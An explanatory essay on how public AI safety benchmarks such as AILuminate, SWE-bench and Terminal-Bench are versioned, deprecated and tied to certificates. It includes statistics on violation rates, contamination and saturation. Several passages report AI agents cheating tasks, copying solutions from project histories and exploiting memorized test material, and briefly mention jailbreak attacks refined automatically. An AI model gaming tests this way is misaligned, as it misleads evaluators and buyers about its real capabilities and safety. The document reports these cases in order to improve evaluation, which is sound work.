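# Versioning Public AI Safety Benchmarks and Migrating Certified Systems

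## What a certificate based on a benchmark says, and what a new version changes

A public AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Its publisher eventually has to revise it because models improve until almost all of them score well, test prompts leak into training data, and users find mistakes in the scoring. Versioning means giving each revision its own identifier, recording what changed and working out how old scores relate to new ones. This work matters more once somebody has issued a certificate based on an old score, because the company that holds the certificate and the customers who relied on it need to know whether it is still valid. Moving certified systems from the old version to the new one (migration) takes rules, time and money.

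So far, few AI certificates are based on a benchmark score. Benchmark publishers have some experience with releasing new versions, but almost none with how a new version affects a certificate. People who work in educational testing and product certification have much more experience.

### A score and its parts

Take an invented example. A company wants a safety certificate for a chatbot, and a testing body sends the chatbot 12,000 prompts, each of which tries to draw out something harmful, such as help with a fraud. Each prompt is an item. The system under test is everything that stands between the prompt and the answer: the language model, its settings, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and any filters. None of these may change while the test runs. Reading 12,000 answers by hand is slow and costly, so a program does it, usually another language model or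 a group of them. This automatic judge marks each answer as acceptable or as a violation of the benchmark's written rules. Here it finds 120 violations, and the violation rate is

120 ÷ 12,000 = 0.01, or 1%.

The testing body follows a certification scheme, the set of rules for testing systems and for issuing, keeping, suspending or withdrawing certificates. The scheme in this example has a pass mark of 1.2%, so the chatbot passes.

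The 1% has a margin of error. If the 12,000 items count as a random sample of all the prompts of this kind that people might write, the standard error of the rate is √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 12,000), about 0.09 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. The judge's mistakes add further uncertainty, as does chance, because the chatbot can answer the same prompt differently at different times.

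The rate also depends on choices unrelated to the chatbot. Suppose the testing body rescores the same 12,000 saved answers with a stricter judge, which marks 60 more of them as violations. The rate rises to 1.5% and the chatbot fails. Harder items would also raise the rate. A benchmark version is therefore one frozen combination of items, scoring rules, judge and test software under one identifier, and a new judge makes a new version even if every prompt stays the same. The pass mark is part of the certification scheme rather than the version, so the scheme's owner can change it without changing the benchmark.

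### How a certificate goes stale

In full, the chatbot's certificate would read something like "On 1 March, build 4 of the chatbot had a violation rate of 1% on version 1.0 of the benchmark, against a pass mark of 1.2%." That will always be true, but its value to a customer who reads it in November depends on whether build 4 is still in use and whether version 1.0 is still a good test.

If the company switched to a newer model over the summer, or rewrote the system prompt, the customer is using a system that nobody has tested. Rerunning version 1.0 of the benchmark on that system would show whether the certified result still holds.

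A change of benchmark is harder to deal with, because the holder has done nothing and the old score may be perfectly sound. Much depends on why the publisher made the change. A version 2.0 that only adds French prompts does not weaken an English result. If the publisher replaced prompts because they had turned up in training data, low violation rates from version 1.0 become doubtful, at least for models that could have trained on those prompts. If it wrote harder prompts because nearly every system was passing, the old result remains correct but is now of little use to a buyer. Once the items differ, a customer cannot conclude that the first chatbot, with its old 1%, is safer than a competitor that scored 1.5% on version 2.0.

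Often both the chatbot and the test have changed between one result and the next. A company that returns after a year with a new chatbot and takes the new version of the test may see its failure rate go from 1% to 1.5%. You can't tell from those two figures alone whether the chatbot got worse or the test got harder. To find out, someone has to run the old chatbot on the new test, or the new chatbot on the old one.

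### AILuminate

AILuminate closely resembles the invented example, down to the number of prompts. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 1.0 of the benchmark for MLCommons, a nonprofit that grew out of a project to benchmark the speed of AI systems. The test covers 12 categories of hazard. Five involve physical harm: violent crime, sex crimes, child sexual exploitation, self-harm (including suicide), and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five involve other kinds of harm: hate, defamation, privacy violations, intellectual property violations, and nonviolent crime such as fraud. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice on health, money, law or elections, are hazards only in some settings.

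Three outside suppliers provided the prompts. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful. Others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safeguards and offers a pretext, such as being a safety researcher. Each language has 24,000 prompts, split into two sets of 12,000, and each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can use the practice set to look for weaknesses. MLCommons keeps the other set hidden for what it calls the Official Test, so that nobody can tune a system to it, and holds more prompts in reserve to rotate in later. Both sets come from the same pool, and a system should score about the same on either.

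Written rules define what counts as a violation for each hazard, and some of these rules are plainly conventions. For example, an answer that gives medical or financial advice is acceptable with a disclaimer and a violation without one, whether or not the advice is accurate. A later version that dropped or tightened the disclaimer rule would change many systems' scores in that category.

The judge is an ensemble of language models, some of which MLCommons fine-tuned on answers labelled by a majority vote of three human raters. MLCommons keeps the make-up of the ensemble secret, because a developer who had the judge could install it as a filter and reach a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system. As a result, outsiders cannot re-grade old answers with the official judge when versions change, and they depend on MLCommons to measure how a new judge affects the scores. The company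 under test cannot do much checking of its own either, because after an Official Test it receives the final grade report but no list of the items it failed, according to MLCommons's FAQ.

The judge makes mistakes, and mostly in one direction. Ghosh and colleagues designed it to miss as few violations as possible, at the price of flagging a good many harmless answers, and they regard its errors as the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. A more accurate judge in a later version would therefore probably lower violation rates across the board without any system having become safer. (The published grades, which run from Poor to Excellent, mostly compare a system with a reference system that the same judge has scored, and this softens the effect.)

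MLCommons defines a system under test as a complete, fixed chatbot, including its filters, any document retrieval, its system prompt and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Any change that affects the path from prompt to answer makes it a different system. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a company that adds a new system prompt to a tested system must present the result as untested, and a company that breaks the rules risks public correction, loss of the trademark or a permanent ban. Taken literally, the rule means that a result no longer applies after the first edit, and operators of commercial chatbots edit them all the time. The rule is hard to enforce because MLCommons tests systems from the outside, without access to their code, and relies on technical measures and periodic declarations from developers to learn whether anything has changed.

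The policy covers changes to the benchmark in less detail. Publishers of results have to give the version number and mark results from withdrawn versions as obsolete. When asked how long a score remains valid, MLCommons answers only that every official score belongs to a specific release, and it sets no expiry date. Its version labels are also slightly inconsistent. In the same answers it calls the English and French safety test v1.1, but in an overview of the AILuminate family it calls the test covering those two languages v1.0. The overview also lists a separate draft benchmark, v0.5, for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards). A buyer who hears only that a chatbot "passed AILuminate" does not know which of these tests it took.

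A good result also has a narrow meaning, whatever the version. Version 1.0, for example, tests one prompt and one answer at a time, and leaves out long conversations and expert attackers. An expert can make attacks much more effective. In a study that Ghosh and colleagues report, the company PRISM Eval automatically refined its attack prompts and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

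### Certificates on test results by late 2026

An AILuminate grade is a published test result, and a certificate would add rules on who may keep that grade and for how long. MLCommons took a step toward certification in February 2026 by announcing the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It planned a testing service that developers can build into their work before release, a framework for benchmarks in other regions, languages and industries, and a Risk Label that would condense benchmark results for buyers and managers without technical training. Of all the schemes on offer in 2026, this label is the most directly tied to a public benchmark, but it was still a plan when announced, with no pass mark, period of validity or named holder. The later overview of the AILuminate family lists grades for tested systems and does not mention a label. MLCommons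 also called the program's benchmarks "iterative by design", so the benchmarks behind the first labels would soon change version.

The British standards and certification company BSI has gone further in selling assessments, though not on public benchmarks. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reported the launch of three schemes in October 2026. The biometric scheme checks whether systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as remote identification and emotion recognition, meet the Act's requirements, and BSI is accredited to do this. The scheme for product risk management assesses how a company handles the risks of a given product, and its description doesn't mention a test score.

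Of the three schemes, the one for large language models is closest to a benchmark certificate. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* offers independent testing of a model that a company has adapted for its own use, against "defined, measurable criteria" for qualities such as accuracy and safety. BSI does not name a pass mark, a customer that has completed the assessment, or any public benchmark among the criteria. If the criteria are private or differ between customers, two companies' results may not be comparable, even if both were tested in the same month.

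BSI has issued a Mark of Trust under an older service, AI Performance. According to BSI's *iVolution is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark* (2026), the consultancy iVolution earned the mark in January 2026 for a product that supplies company boards with information for their decisions. The assessment used test results that iVolution itself had reported. BSI reviewed the evidence, held interviews, checked how the company had recorded its results and then issued a Letter of Confirmation. The mark therefore confirms that the reported figures are accurate, not that they are good enough. BSI blurs this distinction in its announcement by adding that the mark verifies that systems "are not influenced by AI bias". A new version of AILuminate, or of any other public benchmark, would not affect iVolution's mark unless the confirmed figures came from that benchmark.

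Other bodies are at an earlier stage. Germany's TÜV inspection organisations will start a joint certification programme for AI systems in 2027, with three kinds of test. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, reported that they had finished a pilot with a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a provider called CoPilot Pflege, and would use the experience to develop the final test criteria. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), which gives international guidance on how to build such schemes, was also still a draft, open for public comment until 3 November 2026.

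### Certificates for management

Many of the certificates that AI companies already advertise cover an organisation's management system rather than a benchmark result. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for this system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation develops and uses AI. According to BSI (2026), the standard has seven clauses that an organisation can certify against, from leadership and planning to internal audit and corrective action, and an annex of 38 controls on subjects such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of a system. An auditor checks whether these routines exist and whether people follow them. The security company Darktrace holds a certificate of this kind from BSI, and the United Kingdom's national accreditation service has approved BSI to issue them, as BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation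 for AI management system certification* (2026) reports.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to evaluate its performance, but it sets no maximum violation rate for a chatbot. MLCommons says it started its assurance program because the standard sets out procedures and governance without the measurements that would show whether a given model stays within acceptable risk. That description is fair, although MLCommons has an interest in it because it supplies the measurements. In another statement, MLCommons proposes that bodies like ISO set the objectives and benchmark organisations turn them into metrics, which have to change much faster than the objectives.

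A product can also be certified without any test of its model. The *AI Trust Mark* from Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, covers the processes behind a product and at first leaves out direct testing for bias or performance. Buyers have to ask what the certifier examined, because "certified" covers all of these cases. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may have to update its internal test plans when AILuminate moves to a new version, but the certificate contains no score that could become outdated. A Risk Label would contain such a score, and MLCommons would have to decide what happens to it.

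## Deciding when a benchmark must change, how often, and who decides

A publisher that revises its benchmark too late leaves buyers with scores that no longer mean much, but revising too often disrupts results that were still sound. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) lists seven reasons to deprecate a benchmark, which means announcing that people should stop using all or part of it to test current systems. Most of the paper's examples come from tests of ability. The table applies the seven reasons to a safety test for chatbots.

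| Reason | How it might show in a safety test | Response that San Joaquin and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best systems' violation counts differ by no more than chance | Not specified |
| Contamination | A system does better on old prompts than on fresh ones of the same kind | Often partial: remove the leaked items |
| Statistical bias | A chatbot that refuses every request gets a perfect score | Often partial: rebalance the items |
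| Annotation errors | Human reviewers overturn many of the judge's verdicts | Partial or full, depending on how many |
| Task obsolescence | The prompts ask for help that nobody seeks from a chatbot any more | Usually full |
| Invalidated assumptions | The test asks single questions, but customers now let the system act on their behalf | Usually full |
| Semantic drift | A harmless phrase has become a slur since the publisher wrote the rules | Not specified |

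San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds. They compare the list to case law, in which each decision guides the next, so for now a publisher has to decide for itself how many wrong labels are too many.

Full deprecation ends the use of the whole benchmark. In a partial deprecation, the publisher repairs or removes the faulty parts and keeps the rest as a new version. MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, is a good candidate for partial deprecation. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, but reviewers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed, so a publisher could withdraw virology and keep most other subjects. Partial deprecation is also easier on certificate holders. If MLCommons withdrew one of AILuminate's 12 hazard categories, it could calculate each system's violation rate on the other 11 from existing verdicts, whereas a full deprecation would leave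 no categories to recalculate.

Contamination is hard to detect from outside, because only the developer can search its own training data. One method is to compare a system's scores on AILuminate's practice set and its hidden set. If the system does much better on the practice set, its developer has probably tuned it to those prompts. At a violation rate near 1%, a gap of more than about 0.25 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison can't reveal a leak of the hidden set itself. To detect one, MLCommons would have to run prompts that no system has seen.

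### When almost every answer is acceptable

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the best result anyone has observed. It uses the term stagnation when the top systems are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, in which case the scores of a later generation of models may spread out again. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues rated 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks as highly saturated. Saturation was more common in benchmarks with few items and, less clearly, in older ones.

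A system can reach the ceiling of a safety test, a violation rate of zero, without being perfectly safe. If a chatbot's true violation rate is p, the chance that it gives no violating answer to 1,000 prompts is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ 1,000, so a clean result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this "rule of three" to published safety tests and finds, for example, that a clean run on 520 prompts only rules out rates above 0.57%. AILuminate uses 1,000 prompts per hazard, so a chatbot with no violations on the self-harm prompts could still give a violating answer in about one of every 330 such conversations.

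Even this bound holds only if the prompts are independent. Writers often produce families of prompts from a shared template, and a chatbot that handles one prompt in a family well tends to handle the others well too. Kaur shows that with families of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1 within them, the variance of the score is 1.9 times what it would be with independent prompts. The 1,000 prompts then give about as much information as 530 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to nearly 0.6%.

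Comparing two very safe systems is harder still. If one has 6 violations in 12,000 prompts and the other has 12, the second rate is double the first, but chance alone would split 18 violations at least this unevenly about 24% of the time if the systems were equally safe. Comparing the lists of failed prompts can help a little. If the second system failed all six prompts that the first failed, plus six others, the systems would differ only on those other six. Chance would produce such a one-sided difference only about 3% of the time. Otherwise, the comparison requires more prompts. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% violation rate from a 0.5% rate requires about 4,670 prompts per system. By the same formula, distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% requires about 47,000.

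Many publishers do not make such calculations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues, who found that only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Akhtar and colleagues offer a saturation index that could signal when a benchmark should change. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best systems' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. Values near 1 mean strong saturation. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating their study, they treat a test of n items as if it had only √n. This adjustment can greatly change the result for a large safety test. If the best system had 6 violations in 12,000 items and the fifth-best had 12, the index would be 0.98 ("very high" saturation) with the adjustment and 0.14 ("low") without it. A publisher that wants to use the index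 as a trigger should therefore commit to the formula before it sees the scores.

Saturation is less of a problem for certification than for ranking, because a certificate only has to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. If every chatbot on the market really does refuse to help with fraud, they should all pass. Akhtar and colleagues make the same point about ability tests, where saturation can mean that models have mastered the task. The publisher has to check whether the test would still catch a bad system, for example by running each version of the test on a deliberately weak chatbot. Kaur recommends a similar check for attack methods, using a model that is known to have the fault. If the weak chatbot starts to pass, something is wrong with the test. If it still fails while all the commercial systems pass, the test may be working as intended, although developers may also have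 learned to handle the test's particular style of prompt.

If a saturated test needs replacing, harder prompts usually help more than extra ones. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Its failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers. For very rare harms, no benchmark of practical size is enough. If the rate being tested is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a violation cannot double the odds that the true rate is half that rather than the full rate. For these harms, a publisher should stop issuing longer versions and look for other kinds of evidence.

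Researchers have also tried to get more information from saturated items. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested a method in which a judge compares models' correct answers. The method's advantage shrank as the researchers tightened their definition of a saturated item from one solved by the three strongest reference models to one solved by the eight strongest. The method might help rank chatbots by the quality of their refusals, but a certifier cannot use it to measure how often a chatbot breaks the rules.

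### SWE-bench Verified

Errors in a benchmark can go unnoticed for a long time, even when its publisher has checked it carefully. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. It tests ability rather than safety, but OpenAI tracks coding progress under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. To create the benchmark, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older test, with three engineers per problem, and released the 500 that were kept in August 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of those were still faulty.

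By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test was to blame. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the automatic tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed.

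The 138 problems were the ones most likely to be faulty, so 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, well above Epoch AI's estimate. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, only slightly above the record at the time, so faulty problems may have caused much of the plateau.

Contamination, by contrast, inflated scores. OpenAI suspected it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. On one task, the model's written reasoning included information about release notes that described the solution. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material, over up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced original fixes or details of problem descriptions for some tasks. The two faults made each other worse, because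 a model trained on the original fix could satisfy a hidden requirement that an equally able model could not infer.

On 23 February 2026, 18 months after the release, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, mainly because it seemed less contaminated. Later that year OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too, and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were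 copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

A certification scheme that had followed OpenAI's first recommendation would have moved its certificates from one faulty test to another within months. A replacement benchmark needs the same audit as the old version before anyone relies on it.

The first audit also had a gap that would matter more in safety testing. OpenAI looked at problems that a model had failed, which is a good way to find correct answers that the tests rejected but a poor way to find wrong answers that they accepted. An auditor who reviews only the answers that a safety judge marked as violations will likewise never see the harmful answers that the judge missed. A regular audit therefore has to include a random sample of the answers marked as acceptable, even though most of them will be harmless.

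### BenchRisk and its ties to MLCommons

Publishers can also try to estimate in advance how quickly a benchmark will wear out. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, which scores benchmarks on how well they guard against problems that could mislead a user. The paper examines 26 benchmarks and lists 57 such problems, or failure modes, and 196 countermeasures. Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. A countermeasure lowers one or both, and the benchmark earns points for the drop in severity × likelihood.

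For example, a developer that can run a test as often as it likes can gradually tune a system to it. BenchRisk gives this problem a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts access, which BenchRisk judges to cut the likelihood by 0.7, from 1 to 0.3. The remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points in each of five areas and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100.

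Most benchmarks did worst on longevity, which covers whether scores stay meaningful over time. The median longevity score was about 5. AILuminate scored 75, the private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52, and no other benchmark scored above 28. AILuminate also had the highest average across the five areas, at 74.

MLCommons cites these results and calls BenchRisk "an independent framework", but BenchRisk has close ties to MLCommons. Six of its 11 authors (McGregor, Frase, Parrish, Knotz, Chen and Tashev) are also listed as authors on the AILuminate paper by Ghosh and colleagues. BenchRisk began as a list of problems with the draft version 0.5 of MLCommons's safety benchmark, and its authors developed it through two rounds in MLCommons working groups. MLCommons's *AILuminate v1.0 benchmark supporting resources* describes what seems to be an early form of the project, a "Benchmarks'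 Benchmark" that its working group participants built with UL Research Institutes. AILuminate's designers therefore knew about many of the failure modes while they were trying to fix them.

McGregor and colleagues disclose much of this. They mark the three benchmarks that share authors with BenchRisk and warn that their method may favour the benchmarks they studied first. Shared authorship also did not guarantee a good score. The bias test BBQ, which Parrish helped to write, got 0 for longevity, and version 0.5 of the MLCommons test got 21. It is also public record that AILuminate keeps its prompts and judge secret, and its lead rests largely on that secrecy. The word "independent" is still wrong, and a certifier should not treat the score as an outside opinion.

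There is also little evidence so far that benchmarks with high longevity scores last longer. BenchRisk rates a benchmark's precautions, mostly from its public documents, and compares those ratings with how fast model scores rose on only seven benchmarks, which it considers far too few for a conclusion. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, which seems to contradict BenchRisk's emphasis on secrecy. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, and secrecy can prevent models from memorising test items without preventing them from getting better at the task. I think secrecy is a sensible precaution against leaks but a weak one against saturation, which is roughly how Akhtar and colleagues see it.

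### Prompt stewardship

MLCommons acknowledges that AILuminate will also become less useful over time. In April 2026 it set out a plan for a Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, and it was building the first parts that year. It plans to collect statistics on each prompt, such as how difficult it is, how well it separates systems and whether it duplicates another prompt. These measures are based on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. When a prompt stops being useful, a reserve prompt replaces it. After each change, the system checks the whole set again for its balance of hazards, difficulty and language. If one hazard has lost too many hard prompts, for instance, the next group of writers is asked to write more.

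Human reviewers will also judge the answers that are difficult for the automatic judge, and every prompt will have a record of who wrote it, when and why. These records would settle at least one disagreement. MLCommons says humans wrote the 24,000 prompts of version 1.0, while McGregor and colleagues list AILuminate among the benchmarks that intentionally use language models to produce their data.

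The plan works better for a test that produces many failures than for one that produces few. Suppose MLCommons has results from 30 systems with an average violation rate of 1%. Even if all prompts were equally good at eliciting violations, about 74% of them (0.99^30) would not have produced any. MLCommons could not tell from these results which prompts were useless and which would catch the next bad system. It would need results from more systems, repeated runs, or deliberately weak systems that fail more often.

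Removing the prompts that nobody fails would also raise every system's violation rate. Suppose a chatbot has 120 violations on 12,000 prompts, a rate of 1%. If the publisher drops 4,000 prompts that the chatbot never failed, its rate rises to 120 ÷ 8,000 = 1.5%, and it misses a pass mark of 1.2% even though it hasn't changed. Adding replacements as difficult as the original set would avoid most of this problem, but a process that selects prompts for how well they distinguish between chatbots will tend to select harder ones.

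MLCommons had not published its thresholds for retiring a prompt, but promised a technical paper with the selection criteria. Those thresholds will determine how often AILuminate changes. Under the plan, MLCommons would refresh the prompts when technically necessary, without waiting for a scheduled date, which is awkward for anyone who has to issue certificates based on the results.

### How often to change

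In Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, Ryan Marten argues that a benchmark is software and that its maintainers should fix it early and often. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that AI agents carry out through a computer's command line. A typical task in version 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines, so nobody can see at a glance whether it works. New agents also keep finding new ways to cheat and new valid solutions that the tests reject. Marten thinks the quickest way to discover such faults is to release the benchmark and watch what agents do with it, and then publish corrections.

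He also answers the objection that constant changes make scores impossible to compare. When a task changes, the maintainers do only the work needed to update the leaderboard. They keep the old result if the change cannot affect it, regrade the saved work if only the grading has changed, and rerun the agent only if the task itself is different. They use the version number to decide which of these to do.

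This system works well for a leaderboard, whose maintainers hold the saved work and can often rerun the agents themselves. A certificate holder is in a weaker position because it may have replaced the certified chatbot since the test, so that nobody can run the old one again. It may also have promised customers a certified product for the length of a contract. If a correction moves the chatbot below the pass mark, the holder could lose those customers, which is much more serious than falling from third to fifth place on a leaderboard.

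Repeated testing also produces failures by chance. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 1.1% has about a one-in-seven chance of failing a test of 12,000 randomly chosen prompts if the pass mark is 1.2%. If the scheme required a new test with fresh prompts every quarter, the chatbot would have about a 45% chance of failing at least once in a year, although it met the standard throughout.

Users of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability into one score, saw several new versions in less than five months. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1 on 16 June, upgrading three tests, removing one and changing the weights. Version 4.1.1 followed on 6 August, with new grading models that raised scores slightly and left the rankings largely unchanged. On 4 September, version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that, according to Artificial Analysis,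 models had saturated. By the start of November the index had reached version 5.0, and Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed two of the tests introduced in version 4.1, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1, as "legacy" evaluations.

These changes kept the index useful for choosing among the newest models but made older results hard to use. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version, purely because the test had become harder. Sebastian Raschka's gallery of models shows "N/A" as the version 5.0 total for a model not scored on that version, even if it had a score on version 4.3.2. A buyer could not compare such a model with a new one unless somebody paid to test it again.

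A weakness in the case for stability is that certificate holders benefit from an unchanging test even if it is a bad test, because they have already passed it. Buyers want comparable scores, but a stable test that produces wrong results leaves them worse off, and SWE-bench Verified produced many wrong results for 18 months. Marten is right that a broken benchmark does harm for as long as it stays in use.

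Marten's argument is strongest for errors and weakest for new content. A wrong verdict is wrong for everyone, so there is no reason to wait a year before correcting it publicly. Harder prompts or a new hazard category can usually wait, because the old results remain true. Safety prompts are also much simpler than Terminal-Bench tasks, so a careful reviewer can catch most faults in them before release. The judge is more like the software Marten has in mind, because its mistakes often appear only when new systems answer in new ways.

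A certification scheme could therefore adopt a frozen copy of the benchmark for certificates at fixed intervals, perhaps once a year, while the publisher continuously corrects and extends a working version. The scheme would change the frozen copy between those dates only in an emergency, such as a leak of the hidden prompts or an error large enough to move a certified system across the pass mark. Smaller errors would go on a public list until the next date. For AI certificates this is only a proposal, and the right interval would depend on how quickly the benchmark stops being useful, which took less than a year for two tests in the Intelligence Index.

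### Who decides

The publisher knows its benchmark best and is often the only one with access to hidden prompts and saved answers, but it also has reasons not to disclose the benchmark's faults. San Joaquin and colleagues note that benchmark developers may want to protect their earlier work and reputation, and that AI companies have little reason to give up tests on which they do well. Marten, writing from the publisher's side, admits that builders want the leading laboratories to use their benchmarks and are reluctant to point out the benchmarks' flaws. A publisher that sells tests is also tempted to release new versions unnecessarily, because each one brings in fees for new tests.

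MLCommons makes decisions through a working group that anyone can join and that settles design questions by consensus. Its board has members from universities and from small and large companies. This arrangement prevents any one company from dictating a change, but companies whose products are tested still take part. Employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia, for example, co-wrote the AILuminate paper. The project needs their expertise, but they should not have the deciding vote on whether a test has become too easy when their own systems do well on it.

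Outsiders can act against a benchmark without its publisher's consent. OpenAI could speak for SWE-bench Verified because it had created it, but it advised against SWE-bench Pro as an outsider. Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed" while still showing results. Such informal verdicts are quick and work well enough among researchers. A certificate holder, however, needs to know whose verdict counts, because one respected organisation may drop a test in the same month that another keeps using it.

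San Joaquin and colleagues would let government agencies, industry bodies and public-interest groups deprecate benchmarks too, and publish lists of those they have withdrawn. They describe three situations involving a government safety institute and an invented university group that has built a test of whether AI models help people make controlled chemicals. If the group finds faults and withdraws the test, the institute records the decision. If the group has run out of money and does not reply, the institute waits for a set period and then withdraws the test itself. In an urgent case, the institute withdraws the test first and informs the group afterwards. The group can then appeal, repair the test and have the institute direct users to the new version.

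They also propose a version for the European Union. The AI Office, which they think has the mandate under the AI Act, would keep a list of deprecated benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. After a notice from the Office, companies that sell models in the EU would have to update their published test results by a deadline. The proposal comes from a workshop paper and covers published results rather than certificates.

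Anyone who deprecates another party's benchmark should, in their view, offer an appeal with a named contact, a timetable and the chance to propose a partial deprecation instead of a full one. A board of independent experts should review decisions, and the original developers and affected communities should have a say. The appeal is open to benchmark developers "or other parties", which could include certificate holders. Holders have a legitimate complaint if the evidence for a fault is weak, or if a full deprecation would invalidate results that a partial one could preserve. Many also have a motive to appeal just to gain time, so a scheme that allows these appeals should set a short deadline and say in advance whether the old version stays in use until the ruling.

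Finding independent experts may be the hardest part. Akhtar, the first author of the saturation study, is also one of the many contributors to the AILuminate paper, and Reuel, who led the study with her, is an author of BenchRisk. Few people understand safety benchmarks well, and most of them have helped to build one. A panel will have to include some of them, require public declarations of interest, and bar members from voting on a benchmark they helped to make or a test their employer's product has taken.

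## Naming a version: what the identifier must fix and what its numbers should mean

Once a publisher or an outside body has decided to change a benchmark, the revised version needs a name that identifies one exact test, so that everyone who cites it means the same thing. Many publishers also use the numbers in the name to show whether readers can still compare old scores with new ones. Identifying the test mostly takes careful records, but showing comparability with a number or two is harder, and the numbering that most software projects use can mislead readers.

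### What can move a score

A version has to fix the prompt template as well as the prompts, the scoring rules and the judge. The template is the wording the test software puts around each prompt, and it matters because a chatbot that refuses a bare request may comply when other instructions surround it. Each language needs its own label, since a translated prompt is a new prompt and the judge may make different mistakes in French than in English.

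The test software and its environment are easier to overlook. In May 2026 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), nine of those tasks had changed although nobody had edited them. The maintainers had frozen the software image in which each agent worked, but the tasks also relied on online packages and websites that kept changing. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of such tasks at 12. Two people who ran "Terminal-Bench 2.0" a few months apart could therefore have run different tests under the same name.

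Time limits also affect scores. Buchanan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with two different harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools. Under the standard time limits, the model scored about 20 percentage points higher with one harness than with the other. Most of the gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as long, so the model had mainly been running out of time with the slower harness. Chatbot tests have similar limits. For instance, if the test software cuts off long answers, the judge may not see the harmful part.

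If a published grade is relative to a reference system, its identifier also has to fix that system. According to its results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, MLCommons builds the reference system for its grades from the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system earns "Good" if it has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference. A system with a violation rate of 1% would therefore be "Good" against a reference at 1.2% but only "Fair" against a reference at 0.6%.

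### Compatible software and comparable scores

Most software projects use semantic versioning, in which a version has three numbers, major.minor.patch. The patch number rises, say from 1.2.3 to 1.2.4, when developers fix a bug. The minor number rises when they add something without disturbing existing functions, and the major number rises when programs built on the old release may stop working. According to *Understanding Version Management*, a handbook page from EBRAINS, a European platform for brain research, users should be able to tell from the numbers whether they can upgrade safely, what has changed and what the risks are.

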